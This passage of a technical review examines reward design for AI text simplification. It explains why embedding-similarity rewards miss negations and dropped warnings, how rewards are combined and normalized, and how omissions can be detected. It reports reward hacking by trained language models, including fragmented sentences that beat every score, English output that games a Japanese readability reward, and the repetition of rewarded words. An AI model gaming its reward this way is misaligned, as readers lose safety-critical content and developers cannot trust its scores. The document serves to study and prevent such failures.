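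Cao also found that the scores don't match the human scale. Some encoders gave 0.6 or more to pairs that people considered almost unrelated. A cosine of 0.93 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a threshold chosen for one encoder may be far too lenient for another.

Encoders also have difficulty with changed numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could match a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the correct one of two answers that differed only in the number, 20 percent or 5 percent. Thirteen models averaged 54 percent correct, when guessing would get 50. The encoder that RLDE uses to represent documents got 50.6 percent on the main set. Comparing a number with a limit, as this task requires, is harder than noticing that a number has changed. Still, Deng and colleagues point out that "blood pressure is 120/80" and "blood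 pressure is 180/110" are nearly identical in wording, and an embedding that treats them as equivalent could mislead a clinician.

### When a reversal scores better than a paraphrase

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a filter that software developers had already deployed. It was designed to reject a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. The filter accepted all 56 of the meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it, with similarities from 0.832 to 0.9997. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. RLDE's stricter threshold of 0.85 would reject the lowest-scoring of the 56 but would still accept this one.

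The next table shows how well similarity separated harmful rewrites from faithful ones. A score of 1 means every faithful rewrite was closer to the original than every harmful one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the reverse.

| Change | First test set | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
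| Dropped condition or constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

These scores fall below chance because people usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words, whereas a faithful rewrite often replaces most of the words. In Frias's test material, the reversals shared about 72 percent of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared only 6 percent. Good simplification needs full restatement, so a reward for embedding similarity can penalize a thorough explanation in plain words more than a one-word edit that makes a warning dangerous.

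Frias also presents evidence in favour of embeddings. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with scores of 0.79 to 0.90. So these encoders represent the reversal, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. Replacing the filter's encoder with one of these two didn't help on the held-out set, where the replacement scored 0.433. The test sets are small, and Frias alone labelled them.

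This matters especially for RLDE because its edits are so small that the wording before and after always overlaps heavily. A good encoder might still distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones, but the threshold would have to be far above 0.85, and developers would need to set it using pairs of edits like the ones the program makes.

BERTScore, which matches individual tokens, can also miss a small edit. Suppose we delete "not" from the nine-word medicine instruction and ignore the effect on the other words' vectors. The other eight words still match perfectly. If the best remaining match for "not" scores 0.6 (an invented but plausible value), recall is 8.6 / 9, or 0.96. In the 60-word paragraph, it is 59.6 / 60, or 0.993. Frias reports a 2023 finding by Anschütz and colleagues that evaluation metrics learned from models like BERT were insensitive to negation.

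Parkar and colleagues report that RLDE's edits of 747 held-out sentences had a BERTScore of 0.932 against human corrections. The unedited sentences already scored 0.880, and the best system, GPT-4, scored 0.941. Because these scores differ by only about 0.06, conditions dropped from a few sentences would be hard to notice in the average.

### Why one vector can hide a missing sentence

A single change affects a text's embedding less as the text gets longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" produces a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the statement produces a higher similarity of 0.98.

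A missing sentence can be just as hard to detect. Many encoders compute a text's vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, found that a weighted sum of the separate sentence vectors could account for about 88 percent of the variation in a document's vector. As an approximation, then, we can treat the document's vector as the plain average of its sentence vectors. Let there be $N$ sentences with vectors of equal length, and let every pair have cosine $c$. After we remove $k$ of them, the cosine between the old and new averages is

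$$\sqrt{\frac{(N-k)\,\bigl(1+(N-1)c\bigr)}{N\,\bigl(1+(N-k-1)c\bigr)}}$$

For a text of ten sentences, this gives:

| Sentences removed | Unrelated sentences ($c = 0$) | Sentences on one topic ($c = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.837 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 0.707 | 0.957 |
| 8 | 0.447 | 0.856 |

A text of ten sentences about the same topic can lose eight of them and still be above RLDE's similarity threshold of 0.85. The topic determines most of the embedding vector, so the vector for the remaining two sentences points in roughly the same direction as the original. Measurements on real documents agree fairly well with this model. When Lee and colleagues removed half of the sentences from the middle of documents, the median similarity was still 95 percent.

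By that standard, RLDE's score of 0.62 without its semantic penalty is very low for a text that kept 55 percent of its length. The comparison is rough because the encoders and documents differ, but it suggests that the editor was breaking up sentences as well as shortening the text. Embedding similarity may therefore be good at detecting this kind of damage, which would explain why a penalty based on it helped so much. A single warning missing from a fluent text is much harder to detect, though.

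Averaging also represents individual sentences poorly when a text covers several subjects. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) joined ten sentences into one text and compared the text's vector with the sentences' vectors. The more the sentences differed in meaning, the further the text's vector was from theirs on average.

The position of an omission also affects the similarity score. When Lee and colleagues removed the first half of a document, median similarity was 10.6 percent lower than when they removed the second half. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found a similar pattern in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the similarity between a full text and its opening was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for its ending. If a leaflet puts its warnings last, the encoder may give them the least weight.

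### Comparing sentence by sentence

A better check looks for each source sentence separately. Let $s_i$ be the vectors of the source sentences and $o_j$ those of the output sentences. The check finds the closest output sentence for every source sentence and reports the worst match:

$$\min_i \max_j \cos(s_i, o_j)$$

In the example with ten sentences on one topic, removing one gives a whole-text similarity of 0.995. The missing sentence's best match among the other nine is only 0.5, so this check detects the deletion easily. In an average, the matches for the remaining sentences would offset that low score, but here they can't.

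This stricter check can raise false alarms, because a good simplification may deliberately leave out a sentence about the statistical method or split one long sentence into three short ones. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, handles deliberate omissions by assessing every source sentence in two ways. It uses past summaries by clinicians to estimate the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content. It also classifies that content as stated directly, reflected indirectly or left out of the new summary. An omission counts as important only if the content belonged in the summary.

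Working through the source this way is probably also better than showing a language model both texts and asking what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models of the time were poor at noticing omissions, especially when there were few.

Splitting a text into sentences doesn't help if the meaning changes within a sentence. The "withhold" and "administer" instructions were single sentences, and they had a cosine similarity of 0.96. "Do not take this medicine" would probably match the full instruction well too, although the condition about eating is gone. To catch these errors, the check has to test whether the output still supports each individual statement in the original, not just measure similarity.

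## Adding, multiplying and limiting rewards

A score for meaning protects content only if the model loses more reward than it gains by dropping content. So how a developer combines the scores determines what the model can give up for a higher total reward. For example, three invented rewrites of the same source could each be scored from 0 to 1 for readability, word frequency and similarity to the source.

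| Rewrite | Readability | Word frequency | Similarity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Key condition missing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| String of common words | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

An equal-weight average, which works like TESLEA's sum, ranks the faithful version last because a gain of 0.1 on one score makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another, however low that other score already is. Multiplying the scores makes proportional changes matter instead. The word string has about a tenth of the faithful version's similarity, and doubling the other two scores can't make up for that.

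The incomplete version still scores highest when the rewards are multiplied. Leaving out the condition lowers the similarity score by 21 percent but raises the readability score by 80 percent and the word frequency score by 60 percent. The incomplete version would score highest at any similarity above 0.33. The harmonic mean that Rahman and colleagues used gives scores of 0.59, 0.81 and 0.25, the same ranking as the product.

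Giving similarity more weight can fix this case. The faithful version gets a higher weighted average if similarity counts more than 3.5 times as much as each of the other scores, and a higher product if we raise similarity to a power of about 4.5. But a different omission would need different weights, and the developer doesn't know in advance which omissions the model will learn to make.

A floor rejects any rewrite whose similarity is too low. A floor of 0.8 leaves only the faithful version, but with a floor of 0.7 the incomplete version also passes and again scores highest. A penalty like RLDE's is a softer limit. Deducting twice the shortfall below 0.85 would lower the incomplete version's average from 0.82 to 0.62, below the faithful version's 0.65. If the incomplete version's readability were 1.0 instead of 0.9, the two would tie.

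All of this assumes that the faithful version has the higher similarity. Frias found many cases where a harmful one-word edit was more similar to the original than a faithful restatement. If the harmful version scores higher on every measure, it gets the higher reward under any rule that favors higher scores, whether the rule adds them, multiplies them or sets a floor.

### Multiplied rewards in Keep it Simple

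*Keep it Simple*, the 2021 system from which TESLEA took its frequency reward, multiplies its scores. Laban and colleagues chose a product because it reacts to a sharp fall in any single score. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on news articles without any human simplifications to imitate. For each paragraph, the model wrote eight versions, and the baseline was their average reward. The reward is

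$$r = \text{simplicity} \times \text{fluency} \times \text{content} \times \text{checks}$$

Simplicity is itself the product of the frequency reward and a reading-grade score. The target for the grade score depends on the source, so a paragraph at grade 10 should drop by 3.1 grades. The score falls towards zero on both sides of the target, so the model gains nothing by going far below it. The printed pseudocode lacks an absolute value and would give an unchanged paragraph the full score, but the description makes the intention clear. Laban and colleagues first used a fixed drop of four grades, then saw in Newsela that editors simplify hard paragraphs more than easy ones.

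The fluency score has two parts. The first compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the rewrite and the source, and it falls to zero when the rewrite is much less probable. Because this scoring method is fixed, the model being trained could learn to exploit its flaws, for example by altering capital letters. Laban and colleagues therefore added a second part, a classifier that learns to distinguish real paragraphs from the trained model's outputs. They retrained the classifier after every 2,000 new samples so that an exploit could stop working over time.

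The content score uses a fill-in-the-blank test. A program hides all the content words in the source, about 40 percent of the text, and another model tries to restore them after reading the rewrite. The score is the share it gets right. Newsela's human simplifications average 0.76. The test is more fine-grained than comparing two vectors, but a small omission still lowers the score only slightly. A 60-word paragraph has about 24 blanks, so missing one lowers the score by about 0.04. The test also doesn't hide function words, and lists of function words usually include "not".

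The checks set the whole reward to zero when they find a fault. Laban and colleagues added them after seeing common failures in the outputs:

- The length check requires a rewrite to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the source. About 98 percent of the Newsela pairs meet this limit.
- The name check rejects any rewrite that mentions a person, place or other named entity missing from the source. Human editors can do this safely, for example by replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia", but Laban and colleagues found that models mostly introduced errors this way.

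Neither check does much to prevent omissions. A rewrite can cut 40 percent of the original's words and still pass, and removing a name never triggers the name check.

### Leaving out one score

Laban and colleagues also trained three versions, each with one part of the reward missing. In the table, Lexile is a commercial readability measure that the reward didn't use, and content is the fill-in-the-blank score.

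| Reward | SARI | BLEU | Lexile improved | Length kept | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 85% | 0.64 |
| No fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 102% | 0.90 |
| No content score | 0.695 | 0.591 | 65% | 101% | 0.70 |
| No simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 23% | 92% | 0.81 |

Without the fluency score, the model learned to write fragments. One output about a Mars rover begins "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". This demonstrated exploit beats the full model on every score in the table. The fill-in-the-blank score didn't detect it because the fragments keep most of the content words. A held-out measure is also of little use if it has the same weakness as the reward. Lexile played no part in training, but it didn't detect the exploit because it, too, depends on sentence length.

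The evidence for the content score is weaker. In the printed example, the model trained without it leaves out Mars and the 3,000 days the rover spent there. But across the test set, that model kept more content than the full model (0.70 against 0.64). The full model's outputs were shorter, which probably explains some of the difference. On these figures, multiplying in a content score didn't stop the model from trading content for simplicity.

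### The timed reading test

Unlike most work in this field, *Keep it Simple* tested whether people could use the simplified text. Crowd workers read versions of four news articles, each about 200 words long, and answered five multiple-choice questions per article. They had to resubmit until every answer was right. Laban and colleagues excluded people who appeared to be guessing, which left 244 results. "Imitation" in the table is a GPT-2 model trained on Newsela, and ACCESS is an earlier simplification system.

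| Version | Length relative to original | Average time in seconds | Speed-up adjusted for length | Submissions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 174.0 | 1.00 | 4.23 |
| *Keep it Simple* | 0.87 | 142.6 | 1.06 | 4.10 |
| Imitation | 0.97 | 161.0 | 1.04 | 4.70 |
| Human editors | 1.08 | 163.3 | 1.15 | 5.10 |
| ACCESS | 0.96 | 188.5 | 0.88 | 6.69 |

Readers of the *Keep it Simple* versions took 18 percent less time than readers of the originals, a statistically significant difference, and didn't need more attempts. This is much better evidence than a reading grade. But the texts were 13 percent shorter. If reading time rises in proportion to length, the shorter length accounts for about 23 of the 31 seconds saved. That estimate may overstate the effect of length, because length and time were only weakly correlated in the study (0.09).

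The result also depends heavily on one article, about an iceberg. People took 208 seconds with the original and 119 with the *Keep it Simple* version. They took only 104 seconds with the ACCESS version, which was slower than the original on the other three articles, so the original iceberg article seems to have been unusually slow. On average across the other three articles, *Keep it Simple* reduced the time by about 6 percent.

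Five questions can't cover everything in an article. In a story about library camps during the pandemic, the source text states that 54 of 70 camps "were held virtually". The *Keep it Simple* version says they "were held mostly", which leaves out the main point, that the camps were online. The imitation model made the same mistake, so the reward may not have caused it, but none of the scores prevented it.

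The system did poorly on medical text. When Phatak and colleagues compared it with TESLEA on Cochrane abstracts, its outputs had an FKGL of 14.15, barely below the abstracts' 14.42, and their ARI was 1.5 grades higher than the abstracts'. Its SARI was 0.32, against 0.40 for TESLEA, and its BARTScore faithfulness score was 0.030, against TESLEA's 0.366. Phatak and colleagues called the outputs incomplete and "noisy", and suggested that training had been unstable because there was too little medical text. MUSS, which was trained on paraphrases from the web without the multiplied reward, did about as badly, so multiplication is probably not the cause.

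### When a proxy and the true goal can disagree

The three-rewrite example raises the question of whether any proxy is safe to maximize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal answer. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true goal. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

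$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

So one reward prefers $\pi'$ and the other prefers $\pi$. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set. Roughly, this means that at least one policy in the set stays in it after any small enough change to its probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and policies that choose actions according to the current state. Text generation with a length limit fits these assumptions if we treat the source and the words written so far as the state. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only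 those that are nearly deterministic.

For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Suppose the true values of the three rewrites are 1 for the faithful one, 0.2 for the incomplete one and 0 for the word string. A proxy that gives 1 to the faithful version and 0 to the others never contradicts this ranking, so it is safe if a developer only wants to pick one of the three finished texts. The average from the opening table isn't safe, because it scores the incomplete version above the faithful one. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that a given readability score is safe.

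But a language model assigns probabilities to texts rather than picking one from a list, and even three texts allow infinitely many ways to divide the probability. For example, one policy could always write the incomplete version, while another writes the faithful version 10 percent of the time and the string of words the other 90 percent.

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the incomplete version | 0.2 | 0 |
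| 10% faithful, 90% word string | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The proxy now scores the worse policy higher, even though it ranks every pair of individual texts correctly. So a finite set of texts doesn't make the set of policies finite.

The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists somewhere in the set, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts any disagreement, however small. A real model may not satisfy the open-set condition either, because its weights can't adjust the probabilities for every possible partial text independently. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization. The KL penalty and early stopping that Wang and colleagues used for scientific abstracts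 do this.

### Scores with different spreads

GRPO compares the total reward of each rewrite with those of the others in its group and normalizes it into a value called the advantage. If one of the scores that make up the total varies much more than the others within a group, it largely determines the advantage, even when the developer has given all the scores equal weight.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easy Japanese. Their reward added a Japanese readability score to BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. A Llama model with three billion parameters eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was the English sentence "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. It still scored 0.57 on BLEURT, compared with 0.69 for a real Japanese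 translation. This is demonstrated reward hacking, because an English sentence is useless to someone who needs Japanese.

For uncorrelated scores and large groups, Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlation between one score and the advantage equals that score's standard deviation divided by the total's. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their solution is to normalize each score separately before adding:

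$$A = \sum_{k} \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Both correlations are then 0.71. The table shows results for two of the three models tested. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that was not used in the training, compared each trained model's translations with those of the starting model.

| Model and training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
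| Llama, normalized after adding | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, normalized separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen, starting model | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen, normalized after adding | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, normalized separately | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Separate normalization prevented the collapse in Llama. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because neither training score rose by more than 0.01, but the judge preferred the new translations almost nine times out of ten. The preference must come mostly from an improvement that neither score measures, or from some feature that this particular judge favors.

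*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward separately, then normalizes again across the whole batch, and gives another reason for separating the rewards. Suppose a model writes two answers and can earn one point for each of two goals. If the first answer earns nothing, normalizing the total gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer meets one goal or both. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second answer meets both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalizing them discards all information about how an answer reached its total.

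*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a further problem that occurs when one score rises as another falls. The totals in a group can then be almost equal, and dividing by their tiny spread amplifies noise. Suppose one of two rewrites scores 0.90 for readability and 0.50 for similarity, and the other scores 0.50 and 0.91. Their totals differ by only 0.01, but normalization turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, the same values a large difference would give. If each score is normalized separately before they are added, the two cancel out and neither rewrite gains.

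Equal influence isn't always what a developer wants, however. Treating the three rewrites from the start as one group gives these advantages:

| Rewrite | Normalized after adding | Normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | −0.84 | −1.41 |
| Key condition missing | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| String of common words | −0.26 | 0.56 |

Normalizing each reward separately makes the result worse here. Similarity had the largest spread because the word string scored so badly on it, and normalizing removed the extra weight this gave it. Readability and word frequency, which both favour easy text, now together count twice as much as similarity, so training would make the word string more likely.

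### Paying for one goal only after another

Changing the reward weights doesn't reliably change which goal a model prioritizes. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, an open reasoning model, to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short was the easier goal. In a smaller model trained with equal weights on both goals, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. In the 7B model, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

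They then paid the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Normalized after adding | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalized separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditional reward, normalized after adding | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Conditional reward, normalized separately | 57.7% | 12.3% |

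The conditional reward helped most when combined with separate normalization. With ordinary GRPO, it lowered accuracy on three of the five test sets, so Liu and colleagues go too far in claiming that it completely solves the problem of an easy goal crowding out a hard one.

For simplification, the equivalent would be to add the rewards for readability and word frequency only when similarity reaches 0.8. The faithful version would then score 0.95 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.95, the incomplete version 0.75 and the word string 0.10. Unlike giving zero to everything below the floor, this lets a model learn which rewrites were closer even when all of them fail. But whereas a program can check a mathematical answer exactly, similarity only approximates how much meaning is kept, so a model could learn to drop the conditions that hardly affect the similarity score.

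Constrained reinforcement learning, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximizing a reward, also sets a limit on one score while raising another. The limit typically applies to the average over many outputs, and the training program increases a penalty for as long as the average violates it. The average can meet the limit even when many of the texts are bad. If a model writes the faithful version a quarter of the time and the incomplete one otherwise, its average similarity is exactly 0.80, which satisfies a minimum of 0.80 even though three out of four rewrites leave out the key condition.

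### Rewards for learners' vocabulary

A reward can also change during training. Li, Arase and Crespi (2025), in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, wanted simplified sentences to contain words that students of English should be learning at their level. They used PPO to train separate models for levels A, B and C of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2.

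Their first reward gave 1 point for each word from the target level's list and 1.5 for each phrase. Within a few training steps, the model exploited this by producing only a small set of frequent words that earned points, like the word string in the three-rewrite example. The average reward and the distance from the starting model both rose sharply.

The replacement pays less for words that the model overuses. If $p$ is a word's share of all the target words in the model's recent outputs, and $m$ is the number of entries on the list, the word earns

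$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < 1/m \\ e^{-1.2p} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward subtracts a point for each word above the target level. Training with this reward stayed stable, and the vocabulary became more varied. This is surprising because the discount for repeated words is mild. A word that makes up a tenth of all matches still earns 0.89 points, so a model that repeated the same ten words equally often would lose only about a tenth of its reward.

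Li, Arase and Crespi added this vocabulary reward to a score for whether the whole sentence fits the target level, and penalized departures from the starting model. They did not reward keeping the meaning, relying instead on the starting model's ability to paraphrase. Three linguistics students gave yes-or-no ratings of whether the meaning was adequately preserved. They judged that it was in 76 to 83 percent of the outputs, compared with 89 percent of the reference sentences and at most 50 percent of the outputs from the two older methods tested.

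The students didn't rate the starting model, so these figures don't show whether training made omissions more common. Another language model scored both the starting model's and the trained models' outputs for meaning. On TurkCorpus, a standard set of Wikipedia sentences, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.71 for the A-level model but rose to 0.95 and 0.87 for the B- and C-level models. On the researchers' own test set, the A-level model scored higher than the starting model, 0.60 against 0.54. The evidence for content loss at the easiest level is mixed. One A-level output reads, "Jamie is too tired to walk far because she is pregnant." The source says the place she wants to reach is a long way off, but the output doesn't mention a place.

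## How lost meaning is detected and measured

Even after choosing the reward weights carefully, developers need separate checks to find out whether the trained model drops content. These range from scores that a program can compute throughout training to comprehension tests with human readers. The automated scores can be run often enough to catch a problem early, but they miss more problems than the comprehension tests do.

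### Reward against a held-out measure

The easiest check uses saved copies of the model from different points in training. A program scores each copy's outputs on the reward and on a held-out measure, then plots the two curves. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out measure falls, the model is probably exploiting the reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern with reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human opinion. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers for the score of one of these, the proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score,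 which they called the gold reward, rose, peaked and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward over the starting model roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its derivative is zero. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. When $d$ reaches 7.4, the model's performance has fallen back to its starting level.

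Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, training would partly optimise for the noise, but the gold reward would still rise. The fall therefore suggests a worse kind of error, such as a systematic bias towards deletion.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, because it didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend heavily on their settings.

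*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

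$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, so it raises the achievable gain by at most 41 percent. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, letting the model move further adds risk without raising the achievable gain. The law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

These laws describe rewards learned from comparisons. FKGL is a fixed formula, so more data can't correct it, and the held-out score may peak much earlier or later than it would with a learned reward. Plotting the reward against the held-out measure over training works for both kinds of reward, provided that the two don't share weaknesses, as FKGL and Lexile did in *Keep it Simple*. A developer who uses the held-out measure to choose which copy of the model to release slightly optimises for it, so the final evaluation should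 use a different measure.

### Useless texts as controls

Before training starts, a developer can test the scoring program on texts that no reader would want. If any of them scores higher than a faithful simplification, the program is unfit as a reward. Good test texts include a truncated source, a source with words removed at random, and a single word repeated many times. An unchanged copy of the source is also worth testing.

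An invented source reads, "In a randomised trial, two hundred adults with hypertension received either daily medication or a placebo for twelve weeks. Blood pressure decreased by nine points with the medication and by three points with the placebo. Approximately ten percent of participants taking the medication reported dizziness. The investigators excluded patients with kidney disease."

A mostly faithful simplification might read, "Two hundred adults with high blood pressure took part. Some took a drug each day for twelve weeks. The others took a dummy pill. Blood pressure fell by nine points with the drug and by three with the dummy pill. One in ten people on the drug felt dizzy. People with kidney disease could not take part."

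The table compares this version with four controls. It lists the FKGL of each text and the share of its words that also occur in the source, which is a crude score for meaning. Keeping every second word is used as a substitute for random deletion.

| Text | Words | FKGL | Words found in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source | 52 | 12.2 | 100% |
| First two sentences of the source | 35 | 10.8 | 100% |
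| Every second word of the source | 27 | 10.6 | 100% |
| "The." written 52 times | 52 | −3.4 | 100% |
| Simplification | 57 | 2.4 | 53% |

All four controls get better overlap scores than the simplification, because a good simplification replaces words. FKGL ranks three of the controls correctly, but the fourth, "The.", gets the best score of all. It also has perfect overlap, so it would rank first under any weighted sum of the two scores.

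The SARI truncation result described earlier is a partial version of this test. It showed that truncating a text usually scores higher than copying it, but not whether truncation would also score higher than a faithful simplification.

Controls take minutes to run and need no human raters, but they reveal only failures the developer thought to test for. A score can pass all of these tests and still be higher for a fluent text that leaves out a side effect than for one that includes it.

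### Counting the facts that survive

A checker can detect that kind of omission by splitting the source into separate facts and looking for each one in the output. Suppose an early copy of a model wrote the simplification above, and a later copy writes: "Some people with high blood pressure took a drug each day. Others took a dummy pill. This went on for twelve weeks. Blood pressure fell by nine points with the drug."

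| Fact in the source | Early output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| The trial was randomised | No | No |
| Two hundred adults took part | Yes | No |
| They had high blood pressure | Yes | Yes |
| Some took medication daily | Yes | Yes |
| Others took a placebo | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment lasted twelve weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Blood pressure fell nine points with the medication | Yes | Yes |
| It fell three points with the placebo | Yes | No |
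| One in ten people on the medication felt dizzy | Yes | No |
| The trial excluded people with kidney disease | Yes | No |
| **Facts kept** | **9** | **5** |
| **FKGL** | **2.4** | **1.1** |

The grade improves from 2.4 to 1.1 while coverage drops from nine facts to five. Every sentence in the later output is true according to the source, but the output makes the drug look better than it is. A reader wouldn't learn about the dizziness and would credit the drug with the whole nine-point drop, although people on the placebo improved by three points.

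Entailment makes this kind of check precise. A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. Write $x$ for the source, $f_1,\dots,f_n$ for its facts, $y$ for the output and $g_1,\dots,g_m$ for the output's statements. A checker can then test both directions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : y \text{ entails } f_i\}}{n}, \qquad \text{support} = \frac{\#\{j : x \text{ entails } g_j\}}{m}$$

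Coverage is the share of the source's claims that the output keeps, so low coverage indicates omissions. Support is the share of the output's claims that the source backs, and low support indicates inventions. A check for support alone would pass an output that keeps half of the source's claims and adds none, because its support is 100 percent even though its coverage is 50 percent. An unchanged copy of the source scores 100 percent on both measures however hard it is to read, so readability needs a separate test.

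Coverage counts all facts equally, so losing the word "randomised" lowers the score as much as losing the mention of dizziness. It also marks each fact as either present or missing, with no partial credit. If the output said "Blood pressure fell more with the drug," the reader would learn the main result, but the checker would mark both facts as missing because neither figure follows from that sentence.

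### Grading each error

Severity labels separate trivial changes from those that lose the main idea. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) asked crowd workers to compare simplified sentences with their sources and label three kinds of error separately. Insertion adds information, deletion removes it, and substitution changes it. Each kind is labeled 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a real change that preserves the main idea, 2 for a change that loses the main idea, and −1 for gibberish.

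A simplified sentence can get a score of 2 for deleting only a few words. One source sentence allows people to add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence leaves out those four words, so it appears to allow changes to the original document's list, which the source implicitly forbids.

The labels showed that the human-written reference texts often omit a lot. In the simplest Newsela versions, 42.9 percent of the sentence pairs had a level-2 deletion, compared with 3.5 percent in WikiLarge, a dataset built from Wikipedia and its simple-English edition. The Newsela figure overstates the loss, because editors rewrote whole articles and may have moved the information to a neighbouring sentence. But when a model trains on single sentence pairs, those deletions still count as correct.

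Devaraj and colleagues also labelled the outputs of several systems and tested how well automatic scores tracked the errors. They trained a classifier on 1,004 further examples, plus some artificial ones for insertion and substitution. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A correlation near −1 means that similarity to the source falls reliably as errors get worse. F1 ranges from 0 to 100.

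| Error | Agreement | Correlation with embedding similarity | Correlation with BERTScore | Classifier F1, level 1 | Classifier F1, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.639 | −0.724 | −0.748 | 57.1 | 52.1 |
| Insertion | 0.425 | −0.375 | −0.400 | 36.6 | 30.4 |
| Substitution | 0.200 | −0.182 | −0.125 | 19.8 | 9.5 |

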